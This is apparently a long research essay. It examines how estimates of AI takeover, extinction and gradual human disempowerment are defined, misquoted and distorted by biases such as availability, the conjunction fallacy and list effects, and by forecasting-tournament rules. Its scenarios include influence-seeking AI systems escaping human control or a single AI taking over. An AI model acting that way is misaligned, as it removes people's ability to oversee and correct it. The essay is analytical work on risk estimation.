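Other researchers have estimated the risk from slow harms, but their estimates cover smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. The five they expected to do the most severe harm over the next five years included competitive dynamics, concentration of power and false information. They gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome between 2025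 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

A catastrophic outcome here means something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires ten times that much damage. A bad year of AI-enabled fraud might meet the $100 billion threshold without permanently changing anything. So experts are willing to estimate the probability of diffuse harm over a short period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* even includes an estimate for democracies sliding into authoritarianism by 2040. Experts much more rarely estimate the probability that such harms add up to a permanent loss.

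In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven worrying scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, but didn't ask for probabilities. False information worried them most, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening inequality.

That 86% is a share of respondents, while the 5% for extinction or disempowerment is a probability, so the two can't be compared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that a respondent might be very concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Critics could fairly complain that respondents gave a probability for extinction but only rated their concern about slow social harms.

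But the survey also used these ratings for a danger with as clear a causal story as any takeover. One of the eleven scenarios was a dangerous group using AI to make a powerful tool such as an engineered virus, and 73% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about it. The survey separated extreme outcomes from particular problems, so it is weak evidence that researchers avoid putting numbers on diffuse risk.

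AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction. It could check whether this half gave different extinction estimates from the other half. If people who had just thought about inequality and authoritarian rule gave higher estimates, the others were probably leaving out slow routes to extinction.

### How figures become narrower when people quote them

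Christiano's estimates show how a figure can be misread when others report it. On a podcast in the same week as his post, he gave about a 50% chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI. Fortune (2023) reported this after saying that a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" was at the top of his mind, so a reader would reasonably conclude that he gave takeover a 50% chance, more than twice what he believed. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* also used the 50% in its headline, but the article included the 10% to 20% chance of takeover he gave on the podcast.

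*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a widely read 2023 essay, lists Christiano at 10% to 20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35% in a passage that begins with the risk of human extinction. This makes Lifland look about twice as worried as Christiano. But 35% is close to Lifland's figure for existential catastrophe involving AI by any route, and Christiano's nearest equivalent is 46%, so using comparable figures would have reversed their order.

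The list also includes the AI Impacts survey's figure of 5% to 10% for the median machine-learning researcher, although the survey question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Another figure is labelled as answering only "a somewhat related question", but the same is true of several entries without that label.

Writers sometimes present a whole collection of estimates as covering a narrower risk than it does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but its footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, which covers any "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly quotes Bengio's and Amodei's figures to support the claim that misaligned AI is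 a serious threat, although neither man mentions misalignment in the words it quotes.

Broader catastrophes are most often reported as extinction in headlines. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) correctly reports Ord's figure as the chance of existential catastrophe, but its headline refers to extinction. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Under Christiano's earlier definitions, people could permanently lose control and still be alive.

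News coverage can also change the period an estimate covers. The Los Angeles Times article says Hubinger's estimate is for the next decade, but its summary says "this decade". That shortens the period from ten years to little more than three, which makes the same 10% far more alarming. The article also includes a warning from David Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, that we hand more power to AI as it automates more of the economy and society. It gives no number for this risk, so someone who skims the article for odds will find only those of extinction.

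### Twelve figures compared

The table leaves out Irving and Nanda because SMARTmania gives no exact wording for their estimates. "Excluded" means that the definition leaves out most or all diffuse risk. "Included" means that the definition covers at least some diffuse risk but there is no separate figure for it.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Would a slow loss of influence count? | Catch-all category | Diffuse risk |
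|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | No | None | Excluded |
| AI researchers, control wording: 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment because people can't control AI | None | Not if AI systems obey their owners | None | Excluded |
| Hubinger: above 10% | Human extinction from AI | Ten years | Only if everyone dies in time | None | Excluded |
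| Hinton: 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Only if everyone dies in time | None | Excluded |
| AI researchers, general wording: 5% in 2023, 10% in 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | Yes | Any AI-related cause counts | Included |
| AI researchers, 100-year wording: 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Yes, if it is permanent by then | Any AI-related cause counts | Included |
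| Cappelen and colleagues: at least 5% | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | Only if people lose control of their own lives | Optional, for ways to survive | Included |
| Amodei: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | He doesn't say | None | Included |
| Bengio: 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | He doesn't say | None | Included |
| Christiano: 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete | Yes | 15% for other ways | Own number |
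| Critch: 50% | People gradually cede control and die out | Mostly 2030 to 2040 for ceding control | Yes, if it ends in extinction | None | Own number |
| Ord: 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | Unclear | 1 in 50 and 1 in 30, not only for AI | Unclear |

Four of the twelve figures leave diffuse risk out. Seven include at least some of it, but only two of those give it a separate number. The remaining figure, Ord's, could be counted either way. Christiano's, Amodei's, Bengio's and the survey's general estimate are among the seven that include diffuse risk, but writers have quoted them as if they covered only extinction, takeover or misaligned AI. The twelve are well-known figures rather than a random sample, so the proportions could easily differ for less famous estimates.

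## How detail and lists change probability judgments

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, naming loss of control as the cause seems to have raised researchers' estimates of catastrophe, when if anything it should have lowered them. Psychologists have produced the same kind of error in experiments for decades, nearly always on topics other than AI. These experiments show how a clear causal story could raise an estimate, and when extra detail has no effect or lowers it.

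### Dangers that are easy to imagine

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember. But a film or a week of headlines can make a rare event just as memorable.

In a study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), *Judged frequency of lethal events*, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people in the United States die each year from each of 41 causes. They mostly knew which causes were the most and least common, but they made large mistakes about particular ones. The researchers traced these mistakes to how often people hear about a cause and how easily they remember or imagine it. Telling people to avoid the bias didn't help them correct it.

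Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, set such estimates beside death statistics and a count of articles in two newspapers, one on each US coast, taken from alternate months over a year. Four of the causes show the pattern:

| Cause | Deaths per year | People's estimate | Articles in the two newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 99 | 564 | 21 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 506 | 1 |
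| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 528 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 17 |

Asthma killed 19 times as many people as tornadoes, yet people thought tornadoes killed slightly more. After allowing for the true death rates, people's estimates correlated with the deaths reported in two newspapers, at 0.89 for one and 0.85 for the other. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the mistakes, since editors may also print what readers already fear.

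People tended to underestimate causes of death that were undramatic, killed one person at a time and were common in a non-fatal form. Diffuse risk from AI has much the same profile, so this is good laboratory support for the critics. The pattern still appears in Ipsos' *Why do you think fewer people die from disease but more die*, which reports that 16,000 people in 32 countries underestimated deaths from disease and greatly overestimated deaths from violence, car crashes and terrorism.

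Availability can't explain all of this. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so some of the error about tornadoes may have little to do with how dramatic they are. Emotion may also contribute. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested availability against the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by the emotion it provokes.

Deaths from asthma also have a true number, which nobody has for AI takeover. A closer parallel is the debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when scientists warned that newly created organisms might escape from their laboratories. At first people praised the scientists for being responsible in warning of a remote and hypothetical danger. The scarier scenarios then got the most publicity, and many people talked as though the laboratories were already full of dangerous creatures. Slovic and colleagues conclude that merely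 discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. If that is right, publishing estimates of AI takeover could itself raise later estimates.

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

A story that includes two events can't be more probable than either event alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Almost everyone got it right when the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, so the mistake came from how well "feminist" fitted the fuller description.

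Adding a possible cause can make an event seem more likely, which is the effect most relevant here. In July 1982, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, took part in a study at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but their average estimate was more than three times as high.

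Students made a similar mistake about floods, giving a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. In both experiments, as in AI Impacts' survey, different people judged the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

Another experiment points to the causal link as the source of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which removed the connection, only 29% made the mistake.

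Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to ask how likely both are. If the answer to the first question is high, it raises their estimate that both will happen. Someone who reads that an AI system with hostile goals escapes and then takes control may similarly think mostly about whether such a system would succeed, and could easily pay too little attention to whether anyone will build one.

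Naming a cause raised the estimate most reliably when the cause was plausible and people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In another question for the forecasters, adding "a dramatic increase in oil prices" to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that the effect was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. Most AI researchers have heard the takeover story many times, so mentioning it should change their estimates less than it would change a newcomer's.

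Average estimates in these forecasting experiments rose by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4. An effect of that size could raise a 3% estimate of takeover to 10%. It couldn't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, and it might well shrink as estimates approach 100%.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn about scenarios, in words close to the critics' complaint about AI. They say that imagining scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that "can occur in many unlikely ways". Suppose a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The plan sounds likely to work because each step does, but the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. The chance that at least one step fails is 52%, though no single failure looks likely.

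Critics can compare takeover to a plan succeeding, and diffuse risk to the many small ways a plan can fail. But survival can also depend on many things going right, as Lifland and Harms argued, so someone who imagines each safeguard working may underestimate the risk of takeover. Whether the bias raises or lowers estimates of takeover risk depends on which story the estimator has in mind.

### When a list raises the estimate

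Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). People, they argued, attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. If H is a description of the event and A describes the alternative, the judged probability of H is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for support, which is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of the ways the event could happen. This should raise its support by reminding people of some possibilities or making others more prominent.

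Suppose a forecaster's support for an AI catastrophe is 1 and her support for no catastrophe is 9, so her estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1/10, or 10%. She then reads a list that tells her nothing new about AI. If it lists routes to catastrophe and doubles the first figure, her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If it lists ways people might keep AI safe and doubles the second figure, her estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

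In the standard illustration, one group put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others estimated the chances separately for cancer (18%), heart attack (22%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

The list raised the estimate by 15 percentage points and made it more accurate. In Slovic and colleagues' statistics, disease accounts for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide combined, so the original estimate of 58% was far too low. A higher estimate after unpacking can therefore mean that people overlooked something when they answered the general question. Researchers who gave AI Impacts a higher figure for loss of control may have overstated that risk, or those who estimated the total may have understated it.

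Doctors judge a group of diagnoses more probable when more of its members are named, and judge the other diagnoses less probable. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got an average of 50%. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

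The longer list may have helped these doctors by reminding them of appendicitis. In a second experiment, the doctors clearly overshot. Each of 52 physicians estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a 67-year-old man with a heart attack:

- He dies in hospital: 14%.
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%.
- He lives for between one and ten years: 55%.
- He lives for more than ten years: 69%.

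The man must have exactly one of these outcomes, but the averages add up to 164%. All four groups' figures were also higher than those in the medical literature. If different specialists estimate takeover, misuse, war and gradual disempowerment separately, their figures may add up to too much for the same reason, even if each specialist is careful. Adding a separate estimate of diffuse risk to the total could therefore exaggerate the overall danger.

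When 149 medical students judged either the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So the doctors weren't simply exaggerating whatever they were asked about. The excess appears when people judge one named possibility against several unnamed ones.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Later experiments cast doubt on support theory's central assumption. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 students in Britain and the United States a set of short descriptions. One described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the chance that Sarah hates some types of pets, and others the chance that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some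 other types of pets".

These questions mean the same thing, since a child who hates tarantulas or horses hates some type of pet. Across the descriptions, the average answer was 56.2% with no example and 57.3% with a typical one, such as tarantulas. With an untypical example, such as horses, it fell to 44.6%. Having students first memorise a word list that included the example had almost no effect, so the example mattered only when it was part of the question.

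Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that students gave "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "death from a natural cause". They later suggested that people already have typical cases in mind when they judge a category, so naming one doesn't change their estimate, but naming a weak example makes them consider something they find unlikely. People may then average the support for the examples, although support theory says they should add it.

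*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports the same results. Listing typical examples did not change people's probability estimates, while listing untypical ones lowered them. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) also describes conditions in which people's estimates for all the parts add up to less than 100%.

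This is a problem for the inflation claim. If most people already imagine a takeover when they hear "AI catastrophe", then mentioning takeover should barely change their estimate. It is also a problem for people who want diffuse risk taken more seriously, because they often illustrate it with small present-day harms. Kulveit and colleagues' example of a chatbot's hostile personality spreading to other models illustrates a mechanism well, but it seems an unlikely way for human influence to end. A survey question about "catastrophe from chatbot personalities, job losses or some other effect of AI" might get lower estimates than one that mentioned no examples.

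These experiments concerned pets, restaurants and other everyday subjects, so nobody knows whether the effect would carry over to AI risk. AI Impacts' result is also evidence against it, since naming loss of control, surely a typical example of AI catastrophe, doubled the median.

### The car that won't start

A list also leads people to overlook what it leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong with a system. The tree in the study showed reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Two other groups saw only three of the named branches and "all other problems".

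The missing problems still happen to cars, so people who saw a shorter list should have moved them all to "other". Slovic and colleagues report what happened:

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full list | What "other" should have been | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, first short list | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary people, second short list | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
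| Car mechanics, first short list | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Ordinary people moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" on the first short list and 28% on the second. Most of the rest went to the problems still named. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, even though batteries had not become less reliable.

The mechanics, who averaged 15 years' experience, made 41% of the needed adjustment. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as everyone else, which seems harsh, but they still missed more than half. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found a similar bias among managers in the hospitality industry. In a second experiment with the car, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Leaving routes off a list of AI dangers could likewise lower the total probability as well as divide it up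 wrongly.

Describing the branches more fully changed judgments only slightly, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. This suggests that the number of entries a danger has on a list may affect judgments more than the amount of detail in its description.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, attribute such results to partition dependence, the tendency to assign probabilities too evenly across whatever categories are listed. They suggest that people start by giving each category the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. In their five studies, people who knew more about a subject were less biased, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed the effect.

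The car experiment offers a rough check on this explanation. Suppose someone used no knowledge of cars and gave every category an equal share. On the full list, the three branches that were later removed and "other" make up four of seven categories, so they would get 57%. On the short list, "other" is one of four categories and would get 25%, a fall of 32 points. Ordinary people's estimates actually fell by 33 and 38 points, and mechanics' by 23. Partition dependence could account for the mechanics' fall, but ordinary people's estimates fell by more than they would have if people had relied entirely on equal shares. Some of them had probably forgotten that the missing problems existed, as availability would suggest.

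Search and rescue teams divide a search area into segments, give each a probability, and assign the remaining probability to everywhere else, which they call the "rest of the world". According to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), when teams fail to find a lost person in reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and planners were too slow to extend it.

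Hill asked 32 experienced searchers about a fictional missing deer hunter. Half of them considered five segments inside the search area, and the others considered five ways the hunter could have left it. The first group then lowered their estimate of the chance that he was outside the area from 16% to 14%, while the second raised theirs from 19% to 22%. Only 11 of the 32 became more confident in the possibility they had just considered in detail, and long experience as a planner didn't seem to prevent this. The bias therefore exists outside the laboratory, but it can be small, and many people don't show it on a given occasion.

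### A list of AI catastrophes

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave AI researchers a list of this kind. They wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability between five named scenarios and "other scenarios":

- **Superintelligence:** one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and takes control.
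- **The second part of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*:** many AI systems that seek influence eventually escape human control.
- **The first part of the same essay:** society increasingly relies on AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, and people slowly lose the ability to change course.
- **War:** AI makes a catastrophic war happen or makes it worse.
- **Misuse:** people cause the catastrophe by using AI in some other harmful way.

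One of the five scenarios, from the first part of Christiano's essay, is slow and has no decisive moment. Respondents gave it about as much probability as the others, with medians for all five between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was the highest, at 20%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

These results count against a simple version of the critics' claim that estimates favour dangers with a clear causal story. When the list included a slow scenario, researchers didn't rate it as less likely than a sudden takeover. They also gave the largest single share to "other", which covers dangers without a well-known story. Some of those dangers could be sudden, however, so the share given to "other" isn't a measure of diffuse risk.

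But the list may have shaped the answers. With six options, an equal split gives each one 16.7%. The mean answers for the five named scenarios were all within two points of that, between 15% and 18%, while the mean for "other" was 25%. The three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take over, suddenly or slowly, had a median total of 50%. People who knew nothing about AI and divided their answers equally among the six options would have given the same total, so it may not mean that misaligned AI accounts for half of the danger.

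Not all respondents divided their answers equally. About 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every named scenario had someone who gave it 70% or more. These strong disagreements could have cancelled out to produce similar averages. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Fox and Clemen's results suggest that people are most prone to partition dependence when they know least.

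The car experiments suggest that the 20% for "other" may be too low. "Other" had to cover every unnamed danger, and people tend to give such a category less weight than they would give its contents if they saw them listed. It was still the most popular option, so the researchers were clearly trying to allow for dangers the list left out.

A randomised survey could settle much of this. Half of the respondents would see the 2021 list, and the other half a list that merged the two faster takeover scenarios and split the slow one into economic, political and cultural versions. If the combined share for the slow versions were two or three times the share for the original slow scenario, the 2021 figures would mainly reflect how the list divided the scenarios.

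The list had other weaknesses. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios could overlap. For example, a war could be part of a slow loss of control. They also defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided. This includes a nuclear war that well-designed AI could have prevented, although they thought few respondents had considered such cases.

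### One story or several steps

The conjunction fallacy is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an event into steps makes it look too unlikely, because the two describe different tasks. A person who reads a whole story at once responds to how coherent it is, and a plausible cause can make it feel more likely. When someone writes down a probability for each step, every added detail lowers the estimate, because it multiplies the result by a number below 1.

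A forecaster in 1982 might give a Russian invasion of Poland a 2% chance, and a break in diplomatic relations a 10% chance if the invasion happens. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of both. If she instead judges the two events as one story, the 10% may raise her answer to 0.5% or more, even though her views about Poland and diplomacy haven't changed.

The way an estimate was produced therefore gives a clue to whether it is too high or too low. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get 5%, so the more obvious worry is that his figure is too low. If someone gives an interviewer a number after describing how AI could kill everyone, the more obvious worry is that the conjunction fallacy has made it too high. The same fallacy could affect judgments of diffuse risk, since readers who judge Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 as a whole may find it more believable than its parts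 justify.

This explanation comes from laboratory studies, and there is little evidence that it holds for estimates of AI risk. The Good Judgment exercise is inconclusive because its two rounds gave opposite results. AI Impacts' survey comes closest to an experiment on the question, but it compared one short phrase with another, and neither group read a story. The 2021 survey told researchers to assume a catastrophe and asked how likely each scenario was to have caused it, so it can't show whether a story raises the total probability of catastrophe.

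A better test would assign AI researchers to three groups and ask them all to estimate the chance of permanent human disempowerment. One group would read no story first, one would read a story about a takeover, and one would read a story about gradual disempowerment. If stories inflate estimates, both groups that read one should give higher estimates than the group that didn't. If critics are also right that the takeover story has a stronger effect because its causes are clearer, the group that read it should give the highest estimates.

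### Whether takeover is the more familiar danger

Polls of the public suggest that AI takeover comes to mind no more easily than slow harms do, contrary to what critics who appeal to availability assume. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that people would use it to stir up political chaos. That summer, YouGov found that only about four in ten were concerned about AI ending the human race.

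Experts publish most of the headline figures, and their worries differ somewhat from the public's. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of US adults were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts. But the experts were slightly more concerned than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI, at 70% against 66%. False information was also the top concern among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. If availability simply raised whichever danger people hear about most, we might expect misinformation to dominate estimates of AI catastrophe.

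People can easily imagine a harm without being able to imagine how it ends in an existential catastrophe. Most people can picture losing a job to AI, and many have already seen a fake video, but they would find it much harder to picture how millions of such events leave humanity permanently without influence. Few people expect to meet a hostile AI system, but decades of films have shown them what happens if one takes over. People therefore probably think of slow harms when asked about everyday worries, and of takeover when asked about extinction.

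The polls measure concern, not probability, so they can't show how people would divide the chance of a catastrophe among its possible causes. They also predate the news coverage of September 2026, which may have made takeover much easier to imagine. A pollster could find out by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is and then, before naming any causes, asking them to describe the catastrophe they had in mind.

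## How forecasting rules select the risks that get a number

Forecasting sites and tournaments publish probabilities only for the questions they accept, and they prefer questions with a clear answer. The selection claim is that this preference removes diffuse risks before anyone estimates them. Someone who can picture a slow catastrophe may still have nowhere to record how likely they think it is.

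### What a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline, resolution criteria, a judge and a way to score the answers. For example, the question might be whether France's official unemployment rate will be above 10% in December 2030, with the national statistics office as the judge. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 20% gets 0.04 if the rate stays at or below 10% and 0.64 if it goes above. The forecaster with the lowest average score over many questions wins.

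Unemployment has many causes and can rise for years without a decisive moment, but people regularly forecast it. They only have to estimate the unemployment rate on a given date. So slowness alone doesn't make a risk impossible to forecast. The table compares the unemployment question with two harder ones.

| | Unemployment above 10% in 2030 | Human extinction by 2100 | Permanent loss of human influence by 2100 |
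|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | An official rate | Population below a set number | No agreed measure |
| Judge | Statistics office | Any survivors | Experts, who may disagree |
| Deadline | Works | Works | Shows how much influence people have in 2100, but not whether they could regain it |
| Score | Soon after the deadline | In 2100, if anyone is left to do it | Only if the experts agree |

Forecasting questions about gradual disempowerment are especially hard to judge because, if the theory is right, the experts, courts and journalists who would settle them may themselves rely on AI systems by then.

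Extinction questions also break the rule that forecasts must be scorable, since nobody can reward a forecaster who correctly predicts the end of humanity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find earlier events that stand in for the distant outcome. Organisers ask about extinction anyway, so the lack of a usable score can't explain why they leave out humanity's slow loss of influence.

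A panel can sometimes judge an outcome that nobody knows how to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a question with descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, and the Institute reported those percentages as probabilities.

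A forecast that 60% of the panel will choose "slow" can reflect either of two very different beliefs about AI. The forecaster may be sure that six in ten members will choose it, or she may see a 60% chance that all of them will. But the method does specify who will judge a vague outcome and when. For example, the Institute could ask the panel to predict how many members will say in 2040 that people have lost most of their influence over government.

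### What the largest tournament counted

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts in four stages, discussed them in teams and explained them in writing. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

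The tournament asked about two kinds of disaster. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction meant that the population falls below 5,000. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report these median probabilities for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
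| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Both definitions are based on the number of deaths. They would exclude a worldwide dictatorship run with AI if it killed fewer than a tenth of the population, and they would also exclude a comfortable society in which people have no say. Critics most often cite these outcomes as missing from the estimates.

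The five-year window also excludes disasters that kill slowly. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but might not count as catastrophes because the deaths were spread over a few decades. Similarly, if AI-related causes killed 2% of the remaining population every year and nobody was born, 9.6% would die in any five-year period, just under the threshold. After a century, 87% would be dead without the deaths ever meeting the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

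*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) also required AI to be a direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This covers an extinction that almost certainly wouldn't have happened without substantial AI involvement in the year before it. The test suits a sudden attack. But if AI-run industries spent sixty years taking over farmland, until only a few groups of people survived, removing the AI in the final year might come too late to save them. On a strict reading, their extinction would then fail the test. A judge could still call AI a proximate cause, but a slower process leaves more room for doubt.

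The tournament's totals may include some slow AI risk. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, while their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.5%. Medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for the total, so the gap of about 0.5 percentage points isn't a reliable estimate of the risk from unnamed dangers.

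### How the tournament scored distant questions

To score forecasts for years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

This method works even for a question that nobody will ever settle. The organisers could have used it to score forecasts of a permanent loss of human influence, provided the participants understood the question in roughly the same way. So the selection claim is too strong if it means forecasters cannot handle such risks. It is still plausible that organisers choose definitions everyone can agree on, and that a number of deaths is the easiest to agree on.

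Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts, so a participant earns no points for having thought hard about a danger the others ignore. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar and the Institute suggest that this may be because superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

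So far, only near-term forecasts can be scored against real events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. The Institute plans to check more forecasts in 2030. The examples in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* include two kinds of countable event, declared public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths and nuclear attacks with many casualties.

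### How much a deadline of 2100 leaves out

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts, and the sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

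The two groups barely changed their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, with the sceptics' median probability rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's falling from 25% to 20%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The disagreement almost disappeared when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%, whereas their estimates on the earlier question had differed by a factor of more than 160.

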